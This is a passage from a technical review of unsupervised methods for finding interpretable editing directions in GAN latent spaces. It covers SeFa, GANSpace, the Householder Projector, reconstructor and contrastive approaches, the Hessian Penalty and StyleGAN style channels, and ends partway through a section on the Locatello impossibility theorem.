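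The Local Basis paper measured how much the directions vary from image to image by the angles between the subspaces that the leading directions span at different codes. Subspaces at two neighbouring codes were close. Those at two random codes were much further apart, though closer than two random subspaces. W therefore has some global order that one fixed set of directions can capture, but only to a limited extent. GANSpace's subspace was closer to the local ones than SeFa's was, as expected, because GANSpace and the Local Basis both analyse how the mapping network distributes codes, while SeFa analyses only how the synthesis network uses them. The distance therefore does not measure which method separates factors better.

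A local basis gives up the main convenience of SeFa and GANSpace, a slider that someone labels once and then uses on every image.

### An orthogonal, low-rank matrix: the Householder Projector

In *Householder Projector for Unsupervised Latent Semantics Discovery*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2023) keep SeFa's fixed directions and change the generator to suit them. They object that the singular values of A fall off steeply in SeFa, so the first few directions account for most of the change in the styles and each tends to carry several attributes at once. They give A exactly ten singular values of 1 and set the rest to 0, so each modified layer responds to only ten combinations of the numbers in w. An orthogonal A would make all 512 directions equally important, and each would have an effect too small to notice.

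Ordinary training would soon destroy this structure. Song and colleagues prevent that by writing A as USVᵀ, fixing S, and building U and V from Householder reflections:

I − 2hhᵀ/‖h‖²

Each reflection flips the component of a vector along h and leaves the rest alone. A product of reflections is orthogonal whatever the vectors h are, so training can adjust them freely. Fine-tuning starts from the singular vectors of the pretrained weights and updates the whole GAN for about 1% of its original training. This took an hour and a half for FFHQ on four GPUs.

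They compared the result with SeFa on the original generator and with models fine-tuned for the same number of steps using one of two training penalties. *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first penalty, OroJaR, which pushes the output changes caused by different code coordinates to be perpendicular. Wei and colleagues relate this condition to SeFa, because the first layer satisfies it exactly if we rotate the code so that its coordinates run along SeFa's directions, though later layers may not. The second, the Hessian Penalty, discourages one coordinate from altering the effect of another.

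The most informative test used 2,000 faces reproduced in every model by inversion. For each edit, Song and colleagues correlated its strength with six scores, one for identity and five for attributes, and scaled the correlations to add up to 1. The table gives the intended attribute's share:

| Edit | SeFa | OroJaR | Hessian Penalty | Householder Projector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
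| Age | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Gender | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Smile | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.95 |

The improvement is large, especially for eyeglasses. Because the shares are relative, weaker edits alone would not give a model a good score.

The evidence from smoothness is less convincing. On FFHQ, the projector lowered PPL from 1,580 to 966, but the two penalties reached 988 and 993, so most of the drop probably comes from fine-tuning of any kind. Song and colleagues also introduce a version of PPL that steps along the discovered directions. It fell from 0.227 to 0.141 on FFHQ and from 2.991 to 0.099 on a StyleGAN3 trained on painted portraits. However, weaker edits also lower this metric, and replacing large singular values with 1 may have weakened the edits.

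Image quality stayed about the same on StyleGAN2 faces (FID 4.40, against 4.48 before) but worsened on all three StyleGAN3 datasets. On full-body photographs, for example, FID rose from 2.54 to 4.17. Image quality on those datasets was even worse with either penalty. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller batches they used for fine-tuning caused the decline.

The algebra does not support their paper's claim that orthogonality guarantees disentangled directions. As with the path length regularizer, equal singular values do not single out any particular directions, because rotating the ten among themselves, with a matching rotation of U, leaves A and therefore the images unchanged. The particular ten directions must depend partly on their starting point, which is SeFa's top ten for each layer. Song and colleagues tested the projector only by fine-tuning pretrained generators, so it remains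 open whether one trained from scratch, without that starting point, would separate the factors equally well.

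## Training a set of directions to have distinguishable effects

GANSpace and SeFa compute their directions from a formula. Voynov and Babenko instead train theirs, and test them with a second network that predicts from two images which direction produced the change between them. If its predictions are correct, the directions must have different effects. The method needs only a generator that accepts a latent code. Voynov and Babenko tried it on four GANs, none of which was a StyleGAN.

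### The reconstructor

The generator G stays frozen. Training adjusts a matrix A, whose K columns are the candidate directions, and a network R called the reconstructor. Each training example has three steps:

1. Draw a random code z, a column number k and a shift ε between −6 and 6.
2. Generate the images G(z) and G(z + εaₖ), where aₖ is the k-th column of A.
3. Show both images to R, which outputs a guess k̂ of the column and a guess ε̂ of the shift.

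Training then changes A and R together to minimize

E[ L_cl(k, k̂) + λ|ε − ε̂| ]

The classification term L_cl is the cross-entropy, which is large when R gives the true column a low probability. The distance term, weighted by λ = 0.25, measures the error in R's estimate of the shift. Because the error signal passes back through the frozen generator into A, the columns move towards directions that R can identify more easily. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one column at first changed both the digit and its stroke thickness, but after 100,000 steps it changed mainly the thickness.

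Without the classification term, all the columns could become the same zoom. The distance term discourages a direction from turning every starting image into the same fixed picture. R could correctly identify the column from that picture, but the edit would be useless. Since the picture would look the same after a short shift as after a long one, R could not predict ε, and the distance term would stay high.

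The columns also need a fixed length. When Voynov and Babenko left A unconstrained, its columns often grew very long. A long enough shift outweighs the random code z, so almost all images shifted along a given column look the same, which makes classification easy. They therefore either divide each column by its length or require the columns to be orthonormal (perpendicular and of unit length). To make them orthonormal, they take the first K columns of exp(S), where S is a matrix with Sᵀ = −S. The exponential of such a matrix is always a rotation, so training can adjust S freely.

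The versions with unit-length and orthonormal columns found similar directions. Unit-length columns can represent more sets of directions, and *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (2022) chose the method because useful directions need not be perpendicular. Orthonormal columns gave more varied results on anime faces and BigGAN.

Perpendicular columns can still produce nearly the same edit. *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications* found that most latent directions barely change the image. Suppose u and v are perpendicular and equally long, but u has a visible effect and v has almost none. Then u + v and u − v are also perpendicular, yet both produce nearly the same edit as u. Only the classification term discourages such pairs.

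### Accuracy and human ratings

Reconstructor accuracy is the share of image pairs for which R predicts the correct column of A. For comparison, Voynov and Babenko fixed A to random orthonormal directions or to the coordinate axes of the latent space and trained only R.

Eleven assessors with a background in machine learning or computer vision also rated the directions. They saw each direction applied to ten random codes and marked it 1 if it worked consistently and changed a single, easily interpreted factor, and 0 otherwise. The opinion score is the average mark.

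| Measure | Directions | MNIST digits | Anime faces | CelebA-HQ faces | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Random | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy | Coordinate axes | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy | Learned | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Opinion score | Random | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Opinion score | Coordinate axes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Opinion score | Learned | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

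Training clearly helped on digits and anime faces. On CelebA-HQ, it raised accuracy from 0.60 to 0.90 but the opinion score only from 0.29 to 0.30. With 200 learned directions, sampling error alone could be about 0.03, so the ratings give no evidence that a learned direction is more likely to be meaningful than a random one on this generator.

Learned directions and coordinate axes nearly tie on BigGAN, probably for a different reason. BigGAN feeds different parts of the code to different layers, so its axes are not arbitrary. *The Hessian Penalty* (Peebles et al., 2020) reports that some single coordinates already control lighting, colour filtering or background removal.

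The opinion score also ignores repetition, so a set of identical zooms could score perfectly. The assessors sorted the BigGAN directions they had found meaningful into three types:

| Directions | Geometry | Colour | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84% | 16% | 0% |
| Coordinate axes | 17% | 45% | 38% |
| Learned | 45% | 20% | 35% |

All the random directions that changed geometry were zooms. The learned set was therefore more varied than the random directions and gave more control over geometry than the axes did.

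*The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications* suggests that random directions look alike because each contains a little of the same few directions, which account for most of the visible change. In BigGAN, these include head direction, closeness and size. The variance in the speed of image change in BigGAN's 256-dimensional latent space is less than 1% as large across random directions as it is across the main axes of change.

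### The number of directions and the weight of the distance term

Voynov and Babenko varied K on two generators. The last column is the number of directions that people found meaningful.

| Generator | K | Accuracy | Opinion score | Meaningful directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 8 |
| MNIST | 32 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 19 |
| MNIST | 64 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 30 |
| MNIST | 128 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 59 |
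| BigGAN | 15 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 5 |
| BigGAN | 30 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 9 |
| BigGAN | 60 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 23 |
| BigGAN | 90 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 68 |
| BigGAN | 120 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 83 |

With few columns, R can classify them accurately even if each changes several factors, so training does little to separate the factors. Adding columns makes the task harder, and on BigGAN the opinion score rose as R's accuracy fell. But large sets often contain duplicates, so the 83 meaningful directions at K = 120 produce fewer than 83 different edits.

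The results also depend on λ, the weight of the distance term. On MNIST, the default λ = 0.25 gave an accuracy of 0.88 and an opinion score of 0.47. Removing the distance term left accuracy unchanged but lowered the opinion score to 0.27. At λ = 2, the score fell to 0.25 and accuracy to 0.75, because most directions became similar, for example all zooms.

### Using a direction to find the background

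One BigGAN direction turns the background white and leaves the main object unchanged. Voynov and Babenko used it to make training data for saliency detection, the task of marking the main object in a picture. They generated an image, shifted its code along the direction, and made a mask by labelling a pixel as part of the object if its average intensity was below 0.95. They discarded masks that covered less than 5% or more than 50% of the picture, then trained a segmentation network on the rest.

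On ECSSD, a standard set of photographs with hand-drawn masks, the network had a mean absolute error of 0.099 per pixel, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. This was competitive with other methods that use only image-level category labels. BigGAN and an image classifier supplied those labels, and nobody outlined objects in the training images.

The direction fails when a picture has no clear foreground. Applied to coral reefs, it blanks the entire image.

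### Tests on StyleGAN2

*Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models*, which Babenko co-wrote, ran the method on StyleGAN2 in the artificial-image tests described earlier. The method's MIG ranged from 0.073 to 0.160, below both GANSpace and SeFa on all four datasets. The paper points out that the reconstructor method had to find just ten directions and, unlike the other two, has no ranking from which to choose the best ten. Similarly small values of K had also worked poorly on BigGAN, and training lasted 5,000 steps instead of the original 100,000 or more. The comparison therefore probably understates what the method can do.

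Ren and colleagues got a more favourable result on StyleGAN2 faces. They scored how well each method changes one attribute while preserving others, averaged over youth, smile, baldness and blonde hair. Voynov and Babenko's method scored 0.549, compared with 0.534 for SeFa and 0.517 for GANSpace. Its lead came mostly from the youth edit, and SeFa did better on smile and blonde hair.

### Comparing changes instead of classifying them

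Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues (2021), in *LatentCLR*, replace the reconstructor with a contrastive loss, which pulls some pairs of vectors together and pushes others apart. They apply each of K edits to each of N codes and record the change in the features of one chosen generator layer:

fᵢᵏ = G_f(zᵢ after edit k) − G_f(zᵢ)

G_f is the part of the generator up to that layer. A positive pair consists of the changes that the same edit causes in two different images, such as turning the head of face 1 and turning the head of face 2. Changes caused by different edits form a negative pair. The loss for code i and edit k is

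−log [ Σ_{j≠i} exp(sim(fᵢᵏ, fⱼᵏ)/τ) / Σⱼ Σ_{l≠k} exp(sim(fᵢᵏ, fⱼˡ)/τ) ]

Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two changes, and the constant τ controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. The numerator grows when an edit has a consistent effect across images, and the denominator shrinks when different edits have different effects.

The edits can be fixed directions, as in Voynov and Babenko's method, or directions that a matrix or small network computes from the starting code. Training took about 20 minutes on BigGAN and 12 minutes on StyleGAN2. Many edits learned on one bird species also worked on other ImageNet categories. For example, a direction that made the bird sit on a branch also made a bulldog sit or stand.

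To measure the gain, Yüksel and colleagues edited 500 StyleGAN2 faces per attribute and scored them with attribute predictors:

| Edit | Score before | GANSpace | SeFa | LatentCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More smile | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Less smile | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Older | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Younger | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| More lipstick | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
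| Less lipstick | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

LatentCLR increased the age and lipstick scores the most, but otherwise roughly matched GANSpace. Even these gains could come from larger steps, since step sizes are not directly comparable between methods. The scores also do not measure side effects, which Yüksel and colleagues judged by eye on BigGAN. In those images, rotating a husky with GANSpace also tended to show more of its tongue.

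In the paper's user study, 100 people judged 32 BigGAN directions. When asked whether a change was meaningful, they answered "Yes" for an average of 14.37 directions (45%) and "Maybe" for another 10.03. The paper reports that people found 82% meaningful, but it appears to have swapped this figure with the 80.59% it gives for obvious changes. Both percentages count every answer except "No". The study included no random directions for comparison.

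Ren and colleagues compared the two kinds of objective more directly. Their method, DisCo, uses a contrastive loss to train directions together with an encoder that represents each image as a list of numbers. On artificial images of simple shapes, replacing the contrastive loss with a classifier that predicts the direction and shift cut MIG from 0.562 to 0.002. But in a related test, the contrastive loss alone scored 0.134, and two additions raised this to 0.547. One trains the encoder to represent each edit as a change in a single number, which is close to what MIG measures. The other stops treating two edits as a negative pair when their effects are almost identical, because many directions in latent space have the same meaning. All these tests used one random seed.

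### The Hessian Penalty

Peebles and colleagues need neither a reconstructor nor pairs of edits. Their method uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For a single output value g, such as the brightness of one pixel, its entries are

Hᵢⱼ = ∂²g / ∂zᵢ∂zⱼ

An off-diagonal entry of the Hessian measures how much the effect of zᵢ on a pixel value changes as zⱼ changes. If the entry is zero everywhere, raising zᵢ has the same effect on that pixel value whatever the value of zⱼ. The Hessian Penalty is the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries. Each pixel value has its own Hessian, and Peebles and colleagues usually take the largest of the resulting penalties.

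Suppose g = z₁² + 3z₁z₂. A small increase in z₁ changes g at the rate 2z₁ + 3z₂, which depends on z₂. The Hessian has rows (2, 3) and (3, 0), so the penalty is 3² + 3² = 18.

Computing whole Hessians during training would be slow, so Peebles and colleagues estimate the penalty from random vectors v whose entries are +1 or −1:

Var(vᵀHv) = 2 Σ_{i≠j} Hᵢⱼ²

The diagonal entries contribute Hᵢᵢvᵢ², which always equals Hᵢᵢ because vᵢ² = 1. All the variance therefore comes from the off-diagonal entries. A finite difference gives vᵀHv without any derivatives:

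vᵀHv ≈ [g(z + δv) − 2g(z) + g(z − δv)] / δ²

In the example, with δ = 0.1 and z = (0, 0), the vector v = (1, 1) gives (0.04 − 0 + 0.04)/0.01 = 8, and v = (1, −1) gives −4. The negatives of these vectors give the same two values, so the variance is 36, twice the penalty of 18. If g were z₁² + 3z₂ instead, every v would give 2 and the variance would be zero. In practice, two random vectors per code are usually enough to estimate the variance.

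A zero penalty does not guarantee disentanglement. The toy generator from the introduction is linear, so all its second derivatives are zero, yet its two code numbers are entangled. The penalty can also be positive when the factors are separate. If z₁ moves a white square sideways and z₂ moves it up and down, a given pixel is white only when both numbers put the square there, so the effect of z₁ on that pixel depends on z₂. *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation* makes the related objection that the penalty constrains each output value separately, whereas changes in shape, size or rotation affect many pixels together.

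### Training a generator with the penalty

Peebles and colleagues fine-tuned PGGAN generators with 12 latent coordinates, applying the penalty to features in the first ten convolutional layers. One dataset mixed photographs and outline drawings of shoes, and the others contained computer-rendered objects with known factors of variation. After fine-tuning on the shoe dataset, a single coordinate controlled whether the generator produced a drawing (negative values) or a photograph (positive values).

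The table compares fine-tuning with the penalty against the same amount of extra training without it. The last column uses a score from Wei and colleagues that measures how well a network can predict which coordinate changed between two images. Higher is better for this score, unlike for PPL and FID.

| Dataset | PPL, without → with | FID, without → with | Predictability, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
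| Shoes and outlines | 3,154 → 554 | 10.8 → 17.3 | 15.5 → 28.6 |
| One object, four factors | 64.5 → 39.7 | 3.8 → 6.1 | 27.2 → 71.3 |
| Two objects, ten factors | 84.4 → 74.7 | 5.5 → 7.1 | 25.5 → 42.9 |
| One object, only three latent coordinates | 697.7 → 61.6 | 3.4 → 26.8 | 40.2 → 79.2 |

The penalty made the coordinates easier to tell apart and the latent space smoother, but image quality worsened on all four datasets. Separation was also incomplete, because in images with two objects, one coordinate changed the colours of both, although these varied independently in the training images. OroJaR, an alternative penalty by Wei and colleagues, had higher predictability on every dataset in the table.

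The Hessian Penalty usefully encourages the generator to ignore surplus coordinates when there are more coordinates than factors. A coordinate that does nothing lowers the penalty because its off-diagonal Hessian entries are zero. With four factors, only six of the 12 coordinates still changed the image noticeably. Objectives based on distinguishability discourage this. Wei and colleagues point out that a similar training loss can switch off at most one coordinate, since a network could not tell two inactive ones apart. For the same reason, Voynov and Babenko's K columns must all have different effects, even if the generator has fewer than K separate factors.

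### Applying the penalty to a frozen generator

Peebles and colleagues also use the penalty to find directions in an existing generator. They keep BigGAN fixed and train an orthogonal matrix A, as Voynov and Babenko do. They compute the Hessian with respect to movements along A's columns, so training favors directions that do not alter one another's effects.

This gave directions for rotation, zoom and colour on golden retrievers and churches. Unlike Voynov and Babenko's rotation direction, the new one kept a group of dogs facing the same way while turning them. Extreme zooms still changed the background, and some of BigGAN's own coordinates controlled lighting and colour better than the learned directions did. Peebles and colleagues were surprised that the most useful directions repeatedly appeared among the first columns of A, even from different random starting points.

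Other researchers had less success. *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models* reports failing to get convincing results with its own implementation, which was written before the original code was available. In Wei and colleagues' example images of dogs generated by BigGAN, the Hessian Penalty changed rotation and zoom together, and Voynov and Babenko's method changed colour and zoom together.

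### Whether distinguishable effects are meaningful to people

Both code numbers of the toy generator are entangled, but a reconstructor that measured head and hair exactly could always tell which one had changed from the ratio of the two effects (6 to −4 for the first, 8 to 3 for the second). It could then work out the shift from the size of the effects. The loss would be zero, so training would not push the directions to separate the factors. An imperfect reconstructor does better when the effects are further apart, but this doesn't favor pure effects, because two perpendicular mixtures of head and hair are just as far apart.

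The experiments confirm that directions can be distinguishable without being meaningful to people. On anime faces, the reconstructor identified random directions 85% of the time, yet the assessors found none of them meaningful. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) used the same kind of reconstructor with four diffusion models. The model with the highest accuracy (0.93, on celebrity faces) had the lowest opinion score (0.28), and the one with the lowest accuracy (0.77, on digits) had the highest (0.52). Accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for human assessment, though these results do not show that higher accuracy makes directions less meaningful, because the datasets and numbers of directions differed.

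Voynov and Babenko also tried to measure automatically how meaningful a direction is. They trained a classifier to tell images shifted forwards along the direction from images shifted backwards, and used it to label real photographs. They then trained a second classifier on those labelled photographs and tested it on the shifted images. The second classifier should do well if the direction follows a natural factor. On BigGAN, random and learned directions both scored 0.71 and coordinate axes scored 0.65, although people found the axes meaningful more than three times as often as random directions.

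Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues asked people to describe edits to images from a scene-trained BigGAN in their own words, in *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space* (2021). They collected ten descriptions for each of 600 directions per method. Descriptions of the same direction agreed less for GANSpace (0.343 on a measure of similarity in meaning) than for random directions (0.375). Agreement was highest (0.393) for directions chosen to change one layer's features as little as possible. Most descriptions mentioned several changes at once, so Schwettmann and colleagues used regression to estimate a separate direction for each word. This can produce a control for a concept such as "festive", which a search for large or distinguishable changes may miss.

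Like GANSpace's components, these directions still need a person to interpret them. *SCALEX* (2025) raises this objection to methods for diffusion models, including NoiseCLR, which also uses a contrastive loss, and argues that manual interpretation limits large-scale analysis. For a single generator, it takes little time. Voynov and Babenko sorted their directions by the automatic score, then looked through them by hand, which took one person about ten minutes for 128 directions.

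## Single style channels as controls

Adding a direction to w changes the styles of every layer. An editor can also change a single number in a single style. In StyleGAN2, each of these numbers, called a style channel, scales one channel entering a layer's convolution. Together, the style channels make up the style space. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman found that one style channel often controls one local feature, such as how much of an ear is visible.

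The StyleGAN2 that generates 1024 × 1024 portraits has 9,088 style channels. Of these, 6,048 scale the grids of numbers that develop into the picture, and 3,040 belong to side layers that convert those grids into colours. All 9,088 depend on the 512 numbers in w, so W can produce only a small part of style space. Changing one channel alone almost always gives a combination of styles outside that part. No direction in W gives exactly the same edit, and such combinations did not occur in training.

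### Why the axes of style space are not arbitrary

Rotating W can leave the images unchanged, because each layer's matrix can undo the rotation. In style space, the layer uses the style values directly, with no matrix in between. In Karras and colleagues' StyleGAN2, each style value multiplies only the weights applied to its own channel, which has the same effect as multiplying the channel itself.

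Suppose two channels have the values 4 and 2 at some position, and their scales are 3 and 1. The convolution then receives 12 and 2. If we rotated the pair of scales by 45 degrees, they would become about 1.4 and 2.8, and the convolution would receive 5.7 and 5.7. New weights could correct this for one image but not for all, because the weights are fixed and the scales vary between images. To keep every image the same, we can only reorder or rescale the channels, with matching changes to the weights.

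Individual style channels therefore have a role in the computation that the coordinates of w lack (a similar argument applies to single neurons in language models). This makes it possible, but not certain, that a channel corresponds to a recognizable feature.

### Disentanglement and completeness scores

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed a way to score individual code numbers, at a time when most researchers judged disentanglement by eye. The method trains a model to predict each factor from the code and records how much each code number contributes to each prediction. Let Pᵢⱼ be the share of code number i's total contribution that goes to factor j. With K factors, the disentanglement of code number i, as given in *DCI-ES* (2022), is

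Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ

The disentanglement score of a code number is 1 if the number helps to predict only one factor and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. Completeness applies the same formula to each factor, using the share that each code number contributes to predicting it. It is 1 if only one number contributes. The two scores measure what the introduction called modularity and compactness.

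Suppose three of four style channels affect only hair, equally strongly, and the fourth affects only pose. Disentanglement is a perfect 1. Completeness is 1 for pose but 0.21 for hair, so average completeness is 0.60. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) applies both scores to methods for interpreting neural networks.

Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces and labelled them with 40 attribute classifiers. They kept the 31 attributes that were common enough, and for each one used only the faces scoring in the top 2% and bottom 2%. They also tested W+, an extended space in which every layer receives its own w. Informativeness is how accurately the code predicts the attributes.

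| How the images were made | Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One w for all layers | Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| One w for all layers | W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| One w for all layers | Style space | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| A random w for each layer | W+ | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| A random w for each layer | Style space | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

Style space scores highest in both comparisons. However, the scores measure only the coordinate axes of each space, so they would miss any excellent editing directions that W could contain diagonal to its axes. Style space also has almost 18 times as many axes as W, which gives an attribute more chances to line up with one of them. The comparison with W+ is fairer in this respect because W+ has 9,216 dimensions, about as many as style space. Compared with W+, style space's advantage in disentanglement shrinks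 to 0.09, but its advantage in completeness is still 0.17.

### Channels that act on one region

A high score shows that a channel predicts an attribute, not that it controls it. To look for actual controls, Wu and colleagues computed how strongly each cell of a 32 × 32 grid over the image responds to a small change in each channel. A segmentation network, which labels the parts of a picture, marked regions such as hair and mouth. For each region, they selected as many of the most responsive cells as the region contains and computed

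overlap score = (selected cells inside the region) / (cells in the region)²

Dividing the number of matching cells by the square of the region's total cell count favours small regions, where a close match is more informative. If 15 of a mouth's 20 cells match, the score is 0.0375, but if 150 of the hair's 200 cells match, it is only 0.00375. A channel counts as locally active if the same region scores highest in most of 1,000 images and no other region scores highest more than half as often.

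In the face generator, 1,871 of the 6,048 channels (31%) were locally active, and more than half of these affected clothes or hair. The proportion of locally active channels was 15% in a car generator and 8% in a bedroom generator. Most of the locally active channels were in the middle layers. None of the 3,040 colour channels had a local effect.

A single channel can have a very specific effect. For example, separate channels control whether an ear is visible, what shape it has and whether it has an earring. Local effects are not always meaningful. Wu and colleagues examined the most localized channels in each of nine regions of the portraits and judged 37 of the top 45 meaningful, but only 103 of the top 180.

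### Channels for a named attribute

If a user already has an attribute in mind, 10 to 30 example images are often enough to find its channel. Wu and colleagues express each example's styles as distances from the average style, in standard deviations. They then rank the channels by

θᵤ = |mean distance of channel u| / standard deviation of that distance

Here both statistics are computed over the examples, so a channel ranks high if it is far from average in the same way in every example. With 20 examples, a correct channel for sideburns, smiles or grey hair ranked among the top five more than 92% of the time when the search covered only channels active in the right region. InterFaceGAN used thousands of examples per attribute.

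Using 1,000 examples of each of 26 attributes, the researchers checked the top 30 channels per attribute by hand and found single-channel controls for 16 attributes. Some of these controls overlap. Black hair and blond hair share a channel, and the earring channel also affects gender. Bangs have eight channels, each producing a different hairstyle.

The remaining ten attributes mostly combine several visible changes. For example, no single channel makes a face younger, although separate channels control wrinkles, grey hair and eyeglasses. Aging a face convincingly requires combining these channels, which again means finding a good direction. The search also missed channels for arched and bushy eyebrows, which the search by region found.

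To compare side effects, Wu and colleagues adjusted each edit until it changed the target classifier's score by the same amount, then averaged the changes in the other attributes' scores. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, single channels had smaller side effects than GANSpace or InterFaceGAN at every strength tested, and they preserved identity better. All three attributes are among the 16 with a known channel, so the result does not extend to attributes such as age.

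### Choosing a varied set without attribute labels

StyleGAN has thousands of style channels, too many to inspect one by one, and many have nearly the same effect. In *Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them*, Simsar, Kocasari and colleagues automatically select a short, varied list of them. They raise and lower each channel's value in 128 generated images and record where and how much each image changes. They then cluster channels that change the same parts of the image.

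The selection then maximizes a sum of two terms. One rewards channels that resemble many others, so that the list represents the whole space. The other rewards variety:

Σ over clusters: log(1 + total effect of the selected channels in the cluster)

Suppose one cluster contains channels with effects of 5 and 4, and another contains a channel with an effect of 3. The channel with effect 5 comes first because it adds the most. The channel with effect 3 comes next because its cluster is still unused, so it adds log 4 = 1.39, while the channel with effect 4 would add only log 10 − log 6 = 0.51. Choosing the channel that adds the most at each step guarantees at least 63% of the best possible total. Without the variety term, the top 25 channels for faces covered only two regions.

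Twenty-five people rated the top ten edits of each method from 1 to 5:

| Question | GANSpace | SeFa | Selected style channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| How disentangled is the change? | 2.46 | 2.91 | 4.32 |
| How meaningful is it? | 3.45 | 3.26 | 4.20 |

The difference is large, but the comparison favours small edits. GANSpace's first ten components include large changes, such as turning the head, which are more likely to alter other attributes too. The method also depends partly on labelled data, because for faces it uses a segmentation network to merge clusters from different layers.

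Editing real photographs this way is harder. When Wu and colleagues searched directly for the styles that reproduce a photograph, style space gave a closer match than W or W+, but later edits produced the worst artefacts. The extra freedom lets the search settle on styles unlike any the generator normally uses. As a compromise, they trained an encoder to estimate the styles and then refined its estimate for only 50 steps. *GeoNaviDiff* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the generator's limits by training a network to reproduce, in a diffusion model, the effects of channels found with the Fantastic Style Channels method.

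### Poses and expressions need many channels

*Generative Fields* (He, Henderson and Pugeault, 2025) trained a network that gives a generated face the pose and expression of another photograph by adjusting the 4,928 style channels of a smaller StyleGAN2. In ten edits of one face, the 50 channels that changed most in each edit came from a pool of 94, whereas ten sets of 50 chosen at random would have covered about 480. Pose and expression thus depend on dozens of channels rather than one, though these are a small part of style space. Part of the overlap may arise because some channels have larger values than others, which the paper did not correct for. It also did not test whether changing only the top 50 channels is enough to produce the edit.

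The researchers attribute the scale of an edit to how much of the image a layer can influence. In a 256 × 256 image, one position in the third layer's input can affect an area 251 pixels wide, but one in the eleventh layer's input can affect an area only 11 pixels wide. The faces are about 142 pixels wide, so a late layer can't turn a head coherently. When the researchers allowed changes only in the first three layers, the pose matched better than with the first eight (error 0.67 against 0.99), but the expression matched worse (0.028 against 0.016).

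A small group of channels may be enough to control a simple movement. In *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions*, Igaue, Correia-Caeiro and colleagues (2025) trained a StyleGAN2 on images of Japanese and rhesus macaques. Because most available photographs show neutral faces, they animated still pictures with movements taken largely from computer-generated videos, which also supplied expression labels.

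Igaue and colleagues adapted Wu and colleagues' ranking to find channels for opening the mouth. They looked for channels that matter in expressions such as screaming and barking but not in blinking or looking sideways, and chose the top five. They did the same for closing the eyes. In test images of 20 animals, the average of the mouth channels separated open mouths from closed ones, and the average of the eye channels separated open eyes from closed ones, regardless of the individual. Changing the channels produced the expected movements, but they did not measure side effects. They hope to use such channels to measure facial movements automatically. For whole expressions they used InterFaceGAN's directions instead, which worked for screams and blinks but failed for yawns.

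### Gloss in painted images

Some factors are easier to locate by layer than by channel. In *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering*, Jimenez-Navarro, Masia and Serrano (2026) trained a StyleGAN2 without labels on 10,080 painting-like images of objects. The images cover every combination of 20 shapes, four kinds of lighting, seven levels of gloss, six colours and three techniques (charcoal, ink pen and oil). An encoder then mapped each image to W+, which has a separate 512-number vector for each of the 16 layers.

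For each layer, the researchers measured how much information its vector adds about one factor when the others are known, then subtracted the amount expected by chance, estimated with shuffled labels. Shape and lighting were concentrated in layers 0 to 5, gloss in layer 6, painting technique in layer 8 and colour in layers 9 to 15. This order matches the coarse-to-fine pattern of style mixing, but it also shows that layer 6 mostly encodes gloss, a subtle property of materials. A linear model fitted to layer 6 ranked unseen images by gloss with a correlation of 0.97.

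Fitting that model required gloss labels, so only the separation into layers emerged without supervision. The separation also depended on how the images were prepared. In an existing collection, each level of gloss came from a different hand-painted sphere, and in a preliminary experiment the model began to group images by brushstroke instead of gloss. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues therefore rebuilt the images with the same brushstrokes at every level of gloss. Factors rarely vary this independently in ordinary photographs.

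## What unsupervised discovery can and cannot guarantee

GANSpace, SeFa and the trained methods all find directions that people recognize, but none is proven to find directions that match the factors behind the photographs. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2018 that no unsupervised method can guarantee this for arbitrary data. Other researchers have since proved guarantees under extra assumptions, which StyleGAN only partly meets.

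### The impossibility theorem

Suppose images come from a code z with at least two independent coordinates, each controlling one factor. The theorem states that there are infinitely many invertible functions φ with two properties:

- φ(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- ∂φᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere, so every coordinate of φ(z) depends on every factor.

A generator that applies the inverse of φ to its input and then runs the original generator produces the same images with the same frequencies. A method that uses only images, however many it has, therefore cannot determine whether z or φ(z) is the code behind them, and a representation that is disentangled with respect to one is entangled with respect to the other.

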